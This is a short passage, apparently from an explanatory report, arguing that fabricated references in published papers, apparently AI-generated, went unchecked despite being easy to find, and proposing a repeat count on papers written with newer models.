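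Anyone who searched for the titles could have found most of the fakes before these papers were published. The fact that so many got through supports Bender's prediction that the remaining errors would be ones people don't notice. It also shows that errors can cause harm even when they are easy to check, if users don't check them. Repeating the count on papers written with the newest models would give a better idea of whether the lower error rates have reached ordinary work, if researchers could also estimate how many of the references came from AI.
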